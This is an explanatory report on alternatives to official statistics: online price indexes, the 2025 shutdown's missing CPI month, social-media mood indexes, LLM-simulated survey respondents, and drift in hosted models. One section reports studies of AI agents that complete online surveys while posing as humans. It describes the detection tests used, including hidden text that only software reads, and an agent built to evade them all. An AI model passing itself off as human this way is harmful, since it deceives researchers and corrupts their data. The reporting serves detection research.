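Adobe's Digital Price Index uses data on the quantities people bought, which the Billion Prices Project lacked. The data come from software Adobe sells to online retailers to track their sales. Adobe publishes the index's formula and its list of 18 product categories, but keeps the underlying sales records private. Chain Store Age's *Adobe: Online prices fall year-over-year for 26th straight month* (2024) reports that the index fell 2.9 percent in the year to October 2024, the 26th month in a row of year-over-year declines. Official consumer prices rose 2.6 percent over the same year, a gap of 5.5 points.

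Most of that gap probably exists because the two indexes measure different things. Adobe's covers goods that people buy online, including many electronics, and leaves out rent and most services. But chain drift may explain some of it. Adobe weights each monthly price change by purchases in the two adjacent months, using a formula called the Fisher index. That formula drifts down by about 2 percent in Diewert's example when it is chained month to month. Such drift can occur when customers stock up during sales, which are frequent in online shops. Only Adobe has the data to test for it. Adobe may also have stopped publishing the index, since the latest chart on its page in August 2026 was for July 2025.

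Truflation, a data company, publishes a US inflation rate every day. According to its *US Methodology* (2024), it licenses prices from more than 30 providers, including NielsenIQ, Zillow and Amazon, and combines them in 12 categories. It measures homeowners' housing costs using mortgage costs, property taxes and repairs, while the Bureau estimates what their homes would rent for. Truflation publishes its weights, a partial list of its suppliers and a fairly full description of its procedures, and says its algorithms are open-source, but the licensed prices are not public.

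In early 2026 Truflation's inflation rate fell far below the official one. It dropped from 2.48 percent in early December to 0.93 percent on 4 February, according to *Truflation Chief Economist* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. A later Econbrowser post put it at 0.68 percent on 8 February and remarked that a true rate that low would mean the country was close to deflation, which usually comes with very weak demand. The official rate for January was 2.4 percent, about 1.7 points above the 0.74 percent that Truflation showed the day before the official release, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *BLS Data Shows Inflation Slowing, Truflation Says its Even Lower* (2026).

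Truflation argues that its index runs ahead of the official one. After shifting its series by 41 days, Truflation gets a correlation of 0.962 with official inflation from 2011 to 2026. The company advises caution, because inflation was low and stable for most of those years and then had one very large rise and fall. Almost any price data would pick up that swing. Most of the history was also reconstructed, since the index started in December 2021. Truflation adds and removes suppliers every month, and estimates the earlier history of any new source that doesn't go back to 2010. It keeps time-stamped records, so someone with access should be able to run a proper test on old vintages.

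It also sells a version designed to match the official index. Truflation (2026) sorts its prices into the Bureau's categories, applies the Bureau's weights and reports that the result explains 92 percent of the variation in the official series. That sounds very accurate, but the remaining 8 percent can be large. If yearly inflation had a standard deviation of about 2 points over the period, the typical error would be

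$$2\times\sqrt{1-0.92}\approx 0.6\ \text{points}$$

By comparison, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast had a typical error of 0.10 points in its live test against GPT-4 Turbo.

Truflation correctly predicted official inflation of 2.4 percent for February 2026. Its *Official February CPI comes in flat. Real-time data tells another story* (2026) explains that staff made the prediction by lagging the company's data about 45 days and running a regression model. This is good evidence that the data help predict the official figure, at least in a month when the consensus was also right. It does little to show whether Truflation's own headline number, which was far lower, measured inflation better.

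Unlike Truflation's main index, the Bloomberg Price Project copies the Bureau's method as closely as possible. It tracks about 140,000 products and more than 321,000 prices a month, around three times what the Bureau collects. The Advisor Perspectives article describing it, written by one of the economists involved, gives no figure for how far its results have differed from official inflation. Without one, the number of prices is weak evidence of accuracy, because even a large sample would leave out much of what households spend money on if it had no services or sitting tenants.

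### The missing month

During the 2025 government shutdown, the Bureau finished September's figures but could not survey October's prices. It resumed the survey on 14 November and chose not to ask shops and tenants about October afterwards, because the survey is not designed for people to recall past prices. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said during the shutdown, "They cannot go back to the past" (Transport Topics, *The CPI Might Lie*, 2025).

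When a price is missing, the Bureau usually applies that month's price change for similar items. In October it had none to apply, so it repeated the last known price as a last resort, as BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains. For most goods and services, this was September's price. The November figures then included two months of change at once, so what was permanently lost was mainly information about when prices changed.

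Rents were a bigger problem. The Bureau divides its sample of homes into six panels and surveys each one about rent every six months, so it should have surveyed the April panel again in October. It reused April's rents instead, and the October rent index did not change. The level of the index was then too low until the Bureau surveyed the same panel again in April 2026.

In May 2026 a BLS study by Mark Bowman and Craig Brown estimated the resulting error by filling the gap in four other ways. Two simple methods used data from the neighbouring months, and two used the panel's own history since 2021. By these estimates, the published yearly rise in tenants' rents was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points too low through the winter, and the matching figure for homeowners was 0.28 to 0.61 points too low. All the versions converged again in April.

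The April figure also gives a rough way to choose between the estimates for October. The rent index rose 0.49 percent in April, which covered two half-yearly steps at once, or about 0.24 percent each if rents rose evenly. The simple methods had estimated 0.24 and 0.26 percent for October. The most elaborate method had estimated 0.53 percent, which would mean that rents in the same homes fell slightly over the next six months, so the low end of the range is more believable. Rents and their homeowner equivalent are about a third of the index, which suggests that headline inflation was about 0.1 points too low for five months. This partly explains January's 2.4 percent rate, the lowest in nine months.

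The Bureau gave several reasons for not using a model or buying private price data. People might have seen a last-minute judgement as manipulation, the Bureau's software could run only the existing rule without a long delay, and a change of that size requires public notice and a period for comment. Others were free to improvise. The Cleveland Fed filled in October with its own nowcasting model, but only to keep that model running, according to its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI Data* (2025).

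Purchased data survived the shutdown. The Bureau was able to get most of its outside data for October afterward, and it published October values for a few indexes that use them. A company that had been scraping prices all month would also have had prices for food, clothing and electronics. The Advisor Perspectives article says that Bloomberg's data suggest the cost of new tariffs peaked in October, which cannot be confirmed or ruled out using the official index. The Bureau's normal rule required prices for similar goods, and private data could even have supplied them. But the Bureau would have had to choose the supplier, test the data and publish the procedure before October. A standby contract of this kind would be a modest form of level 2 dependence, and Bowman and Brown write that the Bureau may consider better procedures for exceptional cases.

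Private data would have helped much less with rents, where the lasting error was. Rental listings could show what new tenants were paying that month, but most people in the missing panel already had a lease. The Bureau's own November panel was free and was a better guide.

In October and November, the shutdown also interrupted the survey of household spending used to set the index's weights. For most of the 2027 weights, the Bureau plans to scale up the spending it did record, according to its *2027 CPI Weight Information* (2026). Truflation's version of the official index also uses those weights.

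## Can language models or social media stand in for asking people?

Official bodies also measure opinions. Italy's statistical office, Istat, surveys consumer confidence every month, and Britain's ONS asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveys trust in government. Several central banks ask households what inflation they expect, because people who expect prices to rise may spend sooner or ask for higher pay.

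Opinion figures have no benchmark. Statisticians can later check an estimate of jobs against tax records, and pollsters can check a forecast against the election result. But opinions leave no record unless somebody asks for them, so nobody can later count how many Italians felt confident in October. Researchers can only compare an opinion figure with another survey, or with behaviour it should predict, such as spending. When they call a substitute for an opinion survey accurate, they usually mean that it matches a good survey, so they still need that survey to check it.

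### Mood indexes from social media

Istat has published a daily index of the public mood about the economy since 2018, with data going back to February 2016. Istat's *Social Mood on Economy Index* (2024) explains how software collects public posts in Italian on X (formerly Twitter) that contain any of 60 words or phrases taken from Istat's consumer confidence questionnaire. Since late 2021, a second filter of 115 more specific terms has removed some off-topic posts. The software then scores each of the roughly 26,000 daily posts by looking up its words in a dictionary that rates Italian words as positive, negative or neutral, and averaging the ratings. The index is a typical score for the day's posts, shifted so that its average from February 2016 to September 2018 is zero. If an off-topic post goes viral and distorts a day's value, staff replace that value with one based on neighbouring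 days.

The index responds to some news. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it fell to its lowest level since October 2020, when Italy announced its second lockdown, according to Istat's *Social Mood on Economy* (2022). But *The Italian Social Mood on Economy Index During the Covid-19 Crisis* (2022) reports that the start of the pandemic had no significant effect on the original index. Istat later adopted a new dictionary that covers more than three times as much vocabulary, including words coined during the pandemic, and recalculated the whole series. The revised index drops sharply from the beginning of March 2020.

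The new version is probably better, since Italians were clearly worried in March 2020, but it was built with hindsight. In an ordinary month, when nobody knows the answer beforehand, nobody could tell which dictionary was right. Istat's confidence survey couldn't settle the question, because Istat says the mood index tracks something broader and fuzzier than consumer confidence. Istat also warns that X users don't represent the population and that it "cannot ensure the accuracy" of the index for Italians in general.

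Researchers at the Bank of Italy built indicators of expected inflation from millions of tweets. BusinessLIVE's *Bank uses Twitter to predict consumer mood on prices* (2021) reports that the indicators agreed with both actual inflation and Istat's existing measures of price expectations. The researchers could make the second comparison only because Istat was already asking people what they expected.

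Mexico's statistical office, INEGI, took a different approach, described in *Estado de ánimo de los tuiteros en los Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2017). It collected tweets that carried a location, whatever their subject. More than 5,000 university students labelled 4,000 tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with several students judging each tweet. INEGI dropped inconsistent labels and trained a group of machine-learning classifiers on 89 percent of what remained. On new tweets, the classifiers agreed with the labels 80 percent of the time. The resulting index is the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones.

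An 80 percent success rate sounds good, but it weakens the signal. Leave out neutral tweets and suppose that the classifier gets 20 percent of both kinds wrong. If a share $p$ of tweets is really positive, the measured share is

$$0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p$$

A fall from 60 to 50 percent positive would then appear as a fall from 56 to 50 percent, so the index would miss 40 percent of the change. The 80 percent figure also shows only that the software classifies tweets much as students do, and is no evidence about the mood of Mexicans who don't tweet.

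INEGI had a version of this problem when it published its first results in 2015. The two most cheerful states were Nayarit and Quintana Roo, which have small populations and large beach resorts, and INEGI suspected that tourists were masking residents' mood. In 2017, it began assigning each user to the state where they had spent the most time over the past year and reporting residents and visitors separately. Its staff also used a household survey to measure how social media users differ from the rest of the population (Bustos, Coronado and Fraustro).

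Both indexes are at level 2, and neither has continued. Twitter ended free access to its data in February 2023, then closed INEGI's academic account that June and offered access for $120,000 a year. INEGI considered this unaffordable and dropped the index, according to its quality committee's minutes, *Acta de la Segunda Sesión 2023* (2023). Istat changed how it collected posts in 2023 and corrected its series for the slight distortion this caused. The published series ends on 30 September 2024. Istat had added nothing by June 2026 and gives no reason. Its consumer confidence survey continues, and the survey's index rose from 94.2 in July 2026 to 94.5 in August, according to Istat's *Consumer and business confidence* (2026).

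### How synthetic respondents work

Synthetic respondents don't depend on a social media company's data, but they do depend on a language model, usually a commercial one. Researchers differ in the details, but the usual procedure is:

1. Take a list of real people, usually the respondents to an existing survey, with facts such as age, sex, race, education, region and political party.
2. Turn each record into a short description, such as "You are a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who did not go to college and usually votes Republican."
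3. Give the model the description, a survey question and the permitted answers, and ask it to reply as that person.
4. Repeat this for everyone on the list, so that 1,500 records produce 1,500 answers.
5. Add up the answers, with weights if necessary, and compare them with what real people said, if anybody asked them.

*Out of One, Many*, a 2023 paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, made the idea well known. They found detailed similarities between the answers of real people and those of "silicon samples", their term for respondents simulated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They also proposed "algorithmic fidelity" as a standard for how well a model reproduces the patterns in a group's real answers.

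Rothschild and Marlar, who led a task force on AI for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body of US pollsters, separate three uses of synthetic respondents with their colleagues in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026). A pollster can test a draft questionnaire on a model to find confusing questions before any person sees it. The model can fill gaps in real data, which resembles the imputation that agencies already do, except that nobody can write down the model's assumptions. Or a vendor can sell a whole "sample" without interviewing anyone. Rothschild and colleagues consider this last use particularly risky, and it is the one that would amount to level 4 dependence if a statistical office adopted it.

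### What later studies found

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, 2024) tested ChatGPT against the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. ChatGPT adopted the personas of survey respondents and rated its warmth towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied too little, and the relationships between answers and personal traits were often wrong. *Synthetic respondents*, a researcher's notes on the literature, reports that 48 percent of the regression coefficients, which measure such relationships, differed significantly from those in the real survey, and 32 percent changed sign. A changed sign could lead an analyst to conclude, for example, that older people felt warmer towards a group when they actually felt cooler.

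Other tests have found political bias. Von der Heyde and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of Germans from a real election survey and asked how they voted in 2017. It predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left (reported by Rothschild and colleagues). This is serious because elections are an easy subject, with far more published data to learn from than most survey topics.

The polling company Verasight has run some of the most direct comparisons of real and generated survey answers. One compared 1,500 real answers with 1,500 generated ones, using five OpenAI models, and a small, cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, came closest. In another, researchers from across the industry submitted questions on politics, health care, education and daily life, which Verasight put to 2,000 American adults and a matching synthetic sample. Morris and Leff report in *"Synthetic samples" fail to replicate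 human response patterns* that the synthetic sample failed on both political and non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but academic studies have mostly found the same weaknesses.

Other evidence is more favourable. In a 2026 *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well, according to QUT, an Australian university. An experiment's result is usually a difference between the averages of two groups, so a model can predict it without getting individuals right. Consumer confidence is also an average, which makes it a better candidate for this technology than a survey meant to show how far people disagree. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which some models reproduced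 both the overall results of Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, and the differences between groups, though they predicted individuals' answers poorly.

### A right average with a wrong spread

The clearest evidence on the spread of answers comes from inflation expectations. A 2026 working paper by Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three established US surveys. According to a summary in *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), the models' average expectation came within a percentage point of the surveys' average. But 44 to 70 percent of real respondents gave an answer more than three points from the most common one, while almost no synthetic respondents did.

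Suppose a central bank asks 100 people, and 100 synthetic copies of them, how much prices will rise over the next year. The numbers are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern Dalloul and Pfeifer found.

| Expected change in prices | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 15 | 0 |
| 0% | 13 | 0 |
| 3% | 40 | 25 |
| 4% | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | 0 | 25 |
| 10% | 25 | 0 |
| 15% | 7 | 0 |
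| **Average** | **4%** | **4%** |

The synthetic answers would serve a central bank well if it needed only the headline figure. But if it wants to know how many people expect inflation above 5 percent, because they are the most likely to demand large pay rises, the synthetic answers would give it a count of zero when the true figure is 32 in 100.

The narrow spread also makes the average look more certain than it is. The standard deviation is 5.7 points among the real people and 0.7 among the synthetic ones, so the usual formula gives standard errors of

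$$\frac{5.7}{\sqrt{100}}=0.57\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{100}}=0.07$$

The bank would publish a margin of error of about 0.14 points, while a real survey of 100 people would have one of about 1.1. It could shrink the margin further by generating 10,000 respondents at very little cost, but the extra answers would add no information about the public. A margin of error measures the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample of people, and the bank has not sampled anyone.

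### Small groups, wording and new events

A model can also get the overall average right while getting every group within it wrong. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Suppose 70 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support a policy, but a model puts the figures at 95 and 15 percent. If the parties are the same size, overall support is 55 percent either way, but the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 80. A model given little information about a person except their party will tend to make this mistake, because it has to base every answer on party. *Necessary for What?*, a November 2026 paper on what happens when researchers give or withhold demographic details, cites seven studies in which synthetic respondents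 came close to overall opinion but misrepresented the differences between groups.

Errors are harder to predict for small groups and in other countries, where models have less training data. Small and hard-to-reach groups also cost the most to survey, which weakens the case for using models to save money. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that the more expensive a population is to reach, the less accurate its synthetic version will be.

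Results also depend on how the researcher words the prompt. Real surveys are sensitive to wording too, but an agency can ask the same questions for decades. With synthetic respondents, the wording also includes the description of each person, and the model may change between runs. According to the notes in *Synthetic respondents*, no model in a 2025 study by Neumann and colleagues passed all the checks for a minimum standard of reliability.

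New events are probably the biggest obstacle to replacing surveys with language models in official statistics. A statistical office asks about consumer confidence every month because it might have changed since the last survey, for instance after a bank failure or a jump in fuel prices. A language model is trained on text written before the event, and in the review cited above, errors on newer topics remained large enough to matter even when researchers gave the model fuller descriptions of each person. GPT-4 Turbo's inflation nowcasts had the same weakness for months outside its training data. Letting the model search the news would give it information about the event, but the survey is meant to measure how people reacted.

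It isn't clear that newer models are better at imitating the public. Verasight later tried OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were far more capable than GPT-4o-mini at most tasks, and both did worse than it at this one. One possible reason is that developers train models to be helpful and avoid controversial positions, which can suppress minority opinions. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so the result may already be out of date.

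Adding data about real people has helped more reliably. Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of long interviews with each person and got more accurate answers than from a list of traits, and the November 2026 review reports that training a model on past survey data improved some of its predictions. These methods could let an agency ask fewer questions, or ask them less often, but both still require asking people questions. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which proposes a new simulation method, warns that synthetic answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

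### AI agents that answer surveys

AI also threatens some surveys of real people. Many cheap online surveys are opt-in, meaning anyone can sign up and earn a small reward for each questionnaire. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that could operate a web browser by itself and complete such surveys undetected. He wrote that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response" (abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

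Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. They built a questionnaire with 12 tests for AI, such as instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and checks for unnaturally even typing. To learn how often the tests wrongly flag humans, they had 211 people take the survey in person. They kept the five tests that nearly all humans passed and many AI agents failed, then ran the survey on seven commercial platforms.

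| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard (MTurk) | 100 | 41.0% |

People who paste in answers can also fail, so these figures are not the share of AI agents. Still, the flagged answers changed a result. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 0.86 among people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

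They also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could pass them, and it was never caught. It took almost three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 per survey to run, while the survey paid $1. That makes fraud unprofitable at present, but the price of AI may well fall.

Other research suggests that the problem is small on the better platforms. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had submitted since December 2022. The workers had used ChatGPT's help on 1 percent of these tasks, and the rate had not risen in three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the cases. The study covers people who consult a chatbot, not agents that work alone, and it would miss help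 from other AI services, which most of these workers also used. Prolific did little to police the practice. In the 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researcher had made a decision on payment, every worker was paid.

Several survey researchers think Westwood's warning goes too far. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing one questionnaire does not show that an agent can keep up a believable identity on a platform that tracks its members over months. They also complain that nobody can repeat the test because Westwood has not released the code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

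Surveys that choose respondents at random are much safer from fraud. Pew Research Center sends letters to randomly selected home addresses, so a fraudster can't volunteer. Its members answer fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, and Pew estimates that a cheat could earn at most $22 a month. On opt-in sites, it estimates that someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Official household surveys also select their respondents, so letting people answer the US household survey online, as planned, shouldn't expose it to fraud on that scale. An agency that replaced its survey with a cheap opt-in panel would take on that risk.

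### How polling bodies have responded

AAPOR's members amended its code of ethics in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), participants in opinion research are human beings. Researchers must label any AI-generated cases, explain how they produced them, and report how many humans answered. Under the code, words such as "poll" and "survey" should not describe data created by AI. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow the code, including non-members.

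Companies are meanwhile investing in the technology. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (FiftyPlusOne, 2026) reports that Simile, which builds AI systems to predict human behaviour, raised $100 million in February 2026, and that the survey company Qualtrics began letting clients mix synthetic and human respondents the following month. Gallup, one of the oldest polling companies, has started researching whether the technology could work for its business, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. FiftyPlusOne, which averages other organisations' polls, has decided to exclude synthetic ones.

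Pew has experimented with synthetic respondents but does not use them in its published results. Courtney Kennedy, its head of methods, accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but argues that polls exist to give the public a voice. That argument is strong for trust in government, which is measured so that citizens can tell officials what they think of them. It is weaker for consumer confidence, which most users want as a clue to future spending. A synthetic figure that predicted spending better than the survey would be more useful to them, and its predictions could be checked against actual spending data.

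## How can outsiders check an estimate when the data and code are secret?

Vendors usually keep their data private, and often their code too, so even an agency that buys an estimate may be an outsider. The table lists four ways to check an estimate and what the owner has to provide for each.

| Check | What the checker does | What the owner must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the same code on the same data | The code and the data |
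| Rebuild | Applies the same method to new data | A full description of the method |
| Track record | Compares past estimates with later, better figures | Every estimate as first published |
| Random audit | Compares predictions with the truth for randomly chosen firms or people | A prediction for each of them, made beforehand |

When the data and code are secret, outsiders can't rerun an estimate without the vendor's permission, and they can't rebuild it unless the vendor has published its method. They can still check its track record or run random audits, but only if someone outside the company keeps measuring the quantity being estimated.

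### Rerunning and rebuilding

*Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means somebody else can get the same result from the same data and tools. Results reproducibility means a new study with new data supports the original one. Inferential reproducibility means a reanalysis of the data leads to similar conclusions even if the analyst makes different choices. UNECE wants statistical offices to adopt the methods and inferential kinds. It leaves out results reproducibility because offices can't realistically collect new data to confirm their figures.

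Statistical offices also can't publish identifiable replies, so UNECE proposes that a colleague at arm's length from the original work repeat the analysis in-house. A vendor could let an inspector from the statistical office repeat its analysis on similar terms. The public would have to trust the inspector, but that is better than having to trust the vendor.

Rerunning an estimate only catches mistakes in the calculation. Rerunning ADP's method on its April 2020 records would again show 6.1 million private jobs lost, an underestimate that came from counting unpaid workers as employed. Inferential reproducibility is a harder test, which asks whether reasonable analyses of the same data reach the same conclusion. The British shopping data that Fox and colleagues studied fail this test badly, since the choice of formula decides whether prices rose or fell, but only someone with access to the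 data can find that out.

Outsiders don't need the vendor's records to rebuild an estimate from new data. But if their index disagrees with the vendor's, they can't easily tell whether the cause is the data or an undocumented step in the method.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Statistical organisations and central banks already have concrete applications for generative AI, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026). Many of these applications use a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that the company can change the model's weights, the way it splits text into pieces, its default instructions or the software it runs on. The model's name may stay the same. An agency could then fail to reproduce its own figure even if it had kept its code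 and data.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 researchers repeatedly asked the web version of xAI's Grok 4 model to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. The scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, all the scores were between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no version change. The average score from the programmers' interface stayed at 24.8 over the same period, so testing only that interface would not have revealed the change.

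Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes by monitoring 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. Every hour they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely next pieces of text. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, or 0.86 per model per year. At that rate, an office that used one of these models for a year could expect about one change, although the rate varied a lot and OpenAI's 19 models showed none.

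Nobody has confirmed these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of them, two providers said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. Nebius, one of the two that answered, added that it makes changes regularly. The test costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it only works if the service returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 percent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them.

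A change like this can be mistaken for a real change in what the statistic measures. Suppose an office uses a hosted model to sort written survey comments into "worried" and "not worried", and 40 percent are worried. An update then makes the model label 3 percent of the "not worried" comments as worried. The published share rises to 41.8 percent, although nobody's mood has changed. Each month, the office could detect this by running the previous month's comments through the model again. If the worried share of those comments has also risen from 40 to 41.8 percent, the model caused the rise.

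Chishti and Oyinloye propose in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that users also test each new version before relying on it, with separate tests for each kind of failure that matters to them. In their trials, narrow tests uncovered declines that overall scores missed. Such testing helps only if users know an update is coming and can stay on the old version for a while. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that companies eventually retire old versions, after which studies that used them can no longer be replicated.

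The safest option for an agency is to download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run a known version on its own computers. An open-weight model rented from a host may still change, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models. In principle, a vendor that keeps its weights secret could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the same model as last month. At the time of the monitoring study, such proofs took several minutes for one medium-sized model, and they wouldn't show whether the model was accurate.

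### Google Flu Trends and its track record

Outsiders can measure a secret model's accuracy if its owner publishes the estimates and someone else publishes the actual figures. Such comparisons showed that ADP's employment estimates often miss those of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They also exposed the best-known failure of a proprietary nowcast, Google Flu Trends.

Google developed Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already reported this from doctors' records, but about two weeks late. Google tested how well each of 50 million common search queries tracked the CDC's figures. It then combined the best 45 in a linear model, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance. The model matched the CDC's data with a reported accuracy of 97 percent, and Google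 expanded the service to 29 countries.

Google kept the Google Flu Trends algorithm secret. *Psychological AI* reports that when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the model's estimates were too low for months because it had learned that flu comes in winter. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. It also reports that the new version overestimated doctor visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013 it overestimated the peak of the epidemic by more than 140 percent, according to *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*. Google updated the model in 2013 and 2014, then closed the service in August 2015.

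Outsiders could tell without the code that the model was biased, because it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and random errors would have fallen about equally on both sides. The bias may have arisen because news about flu led healthy people to search for it, or because the model was overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidents of its training data. The engineers had only 1,152 data points to choose from among 50 million search terms, as *Modernizing the Methods and Analytics Curricula for Health Science Doctoral Programs* notes, so many terms would have matched the flu figures by luck. Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders could not confirm either without the list of terms.

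*Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?* quotes a 2014 review in which David Lazer and colleagues wrote that most of the big data that had become popular were "not the output of instruments designed to produce valid and reliable data". The same is true of payroll records and online profiles.

A track record takes time to build, and it describes only past performance. Google's flu estimates looked excellent until a new kind of flu appeared. The vendor must also keep its old estimates unchanged, because revising them would hide errors that outsiders could find by testing the original estimates.

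### Why size does not replace random selection

Vendors often defend their estimates by pointing to the size of their data. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much that is worth in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). For any dataset, the gap between its average and the average of the whole population is exactly

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

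Here $f$ is the share of the population in the data, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of whatever is being measured, such as job growth. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly being in the data is related to the value being measured. Random selection keeps $\rho$ extremely close to zero. If nobody controls who gets into the data, $\rho$ can be much larger and still look tiny.

If a payroll company's records cover a fifth of all workers, so $f=0.2$, and $\rho$ is only 0.005, the error is $0.005\times\sqrt{0.8/0.2}=0.01$ standard deviations. The average of a random sample of 10,000 has the same typical error, $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. In an economy with 134 million private jobs, the company's 27 million records would give an average about as accurate as 10,000 random ones.

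If growth has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a correlation of 0.005 means that the company's clients grow 0.19 points faster on average than non-clients. Any payroll company's clients could easily differ by that much.

Meng's formula also gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate, which is roughly $\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$.

| Share of population in the data | $\rho=0.005$ | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=0.05$ |
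|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,100 | 530 | 21 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| 95% | 760,000 | 190,000 | 7,600 |

Halving $\rho$ quadruples the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. Extra coverage helps most when coverage is almost complete, which is why the tax records behind the jobs benchmark are so valuable even though they are not a random sample.

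Surprisingly, this table doesn't include the population's size. In the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a $\rho$ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error, which ignores $\rho$, would be minuscule. Meng describes this as a paradox in which more data make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

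The same pattern appeared again in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that estimates of Trump's vote were within the normal margin of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but more than 10 standard errors off in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

A vendor can't calculate its own $\rho$ from its records alone, because they contain no direct evidence about how the people left out differ from those included. That evidence can come only from comparing the vendor's estimate with the true value.

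### Three surveys of vaccination

In 2021, the CDC was counting every first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used that count as a benchmark for three surveys that asked American adults whether they had been vaccinated.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
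|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey was less accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people would have been. When half the population is vaccinated, a random sample of 10 has a standard error of about 16 points, which is close to the errors in the table. The Facebook survey's published margins of error were too small to see on a chart. The Axios-Ipsos margins were the widest of the three, and they contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

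Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a random sample of home addresses, and it gives tablets and internet access to members who have none. The Facebook survey invited active Facebook users and didn't weight by education. Its weighted sample underrepresented adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race and still greatly overestimated vaccination, so weighting by known traits doesn't reliably remove the bias.

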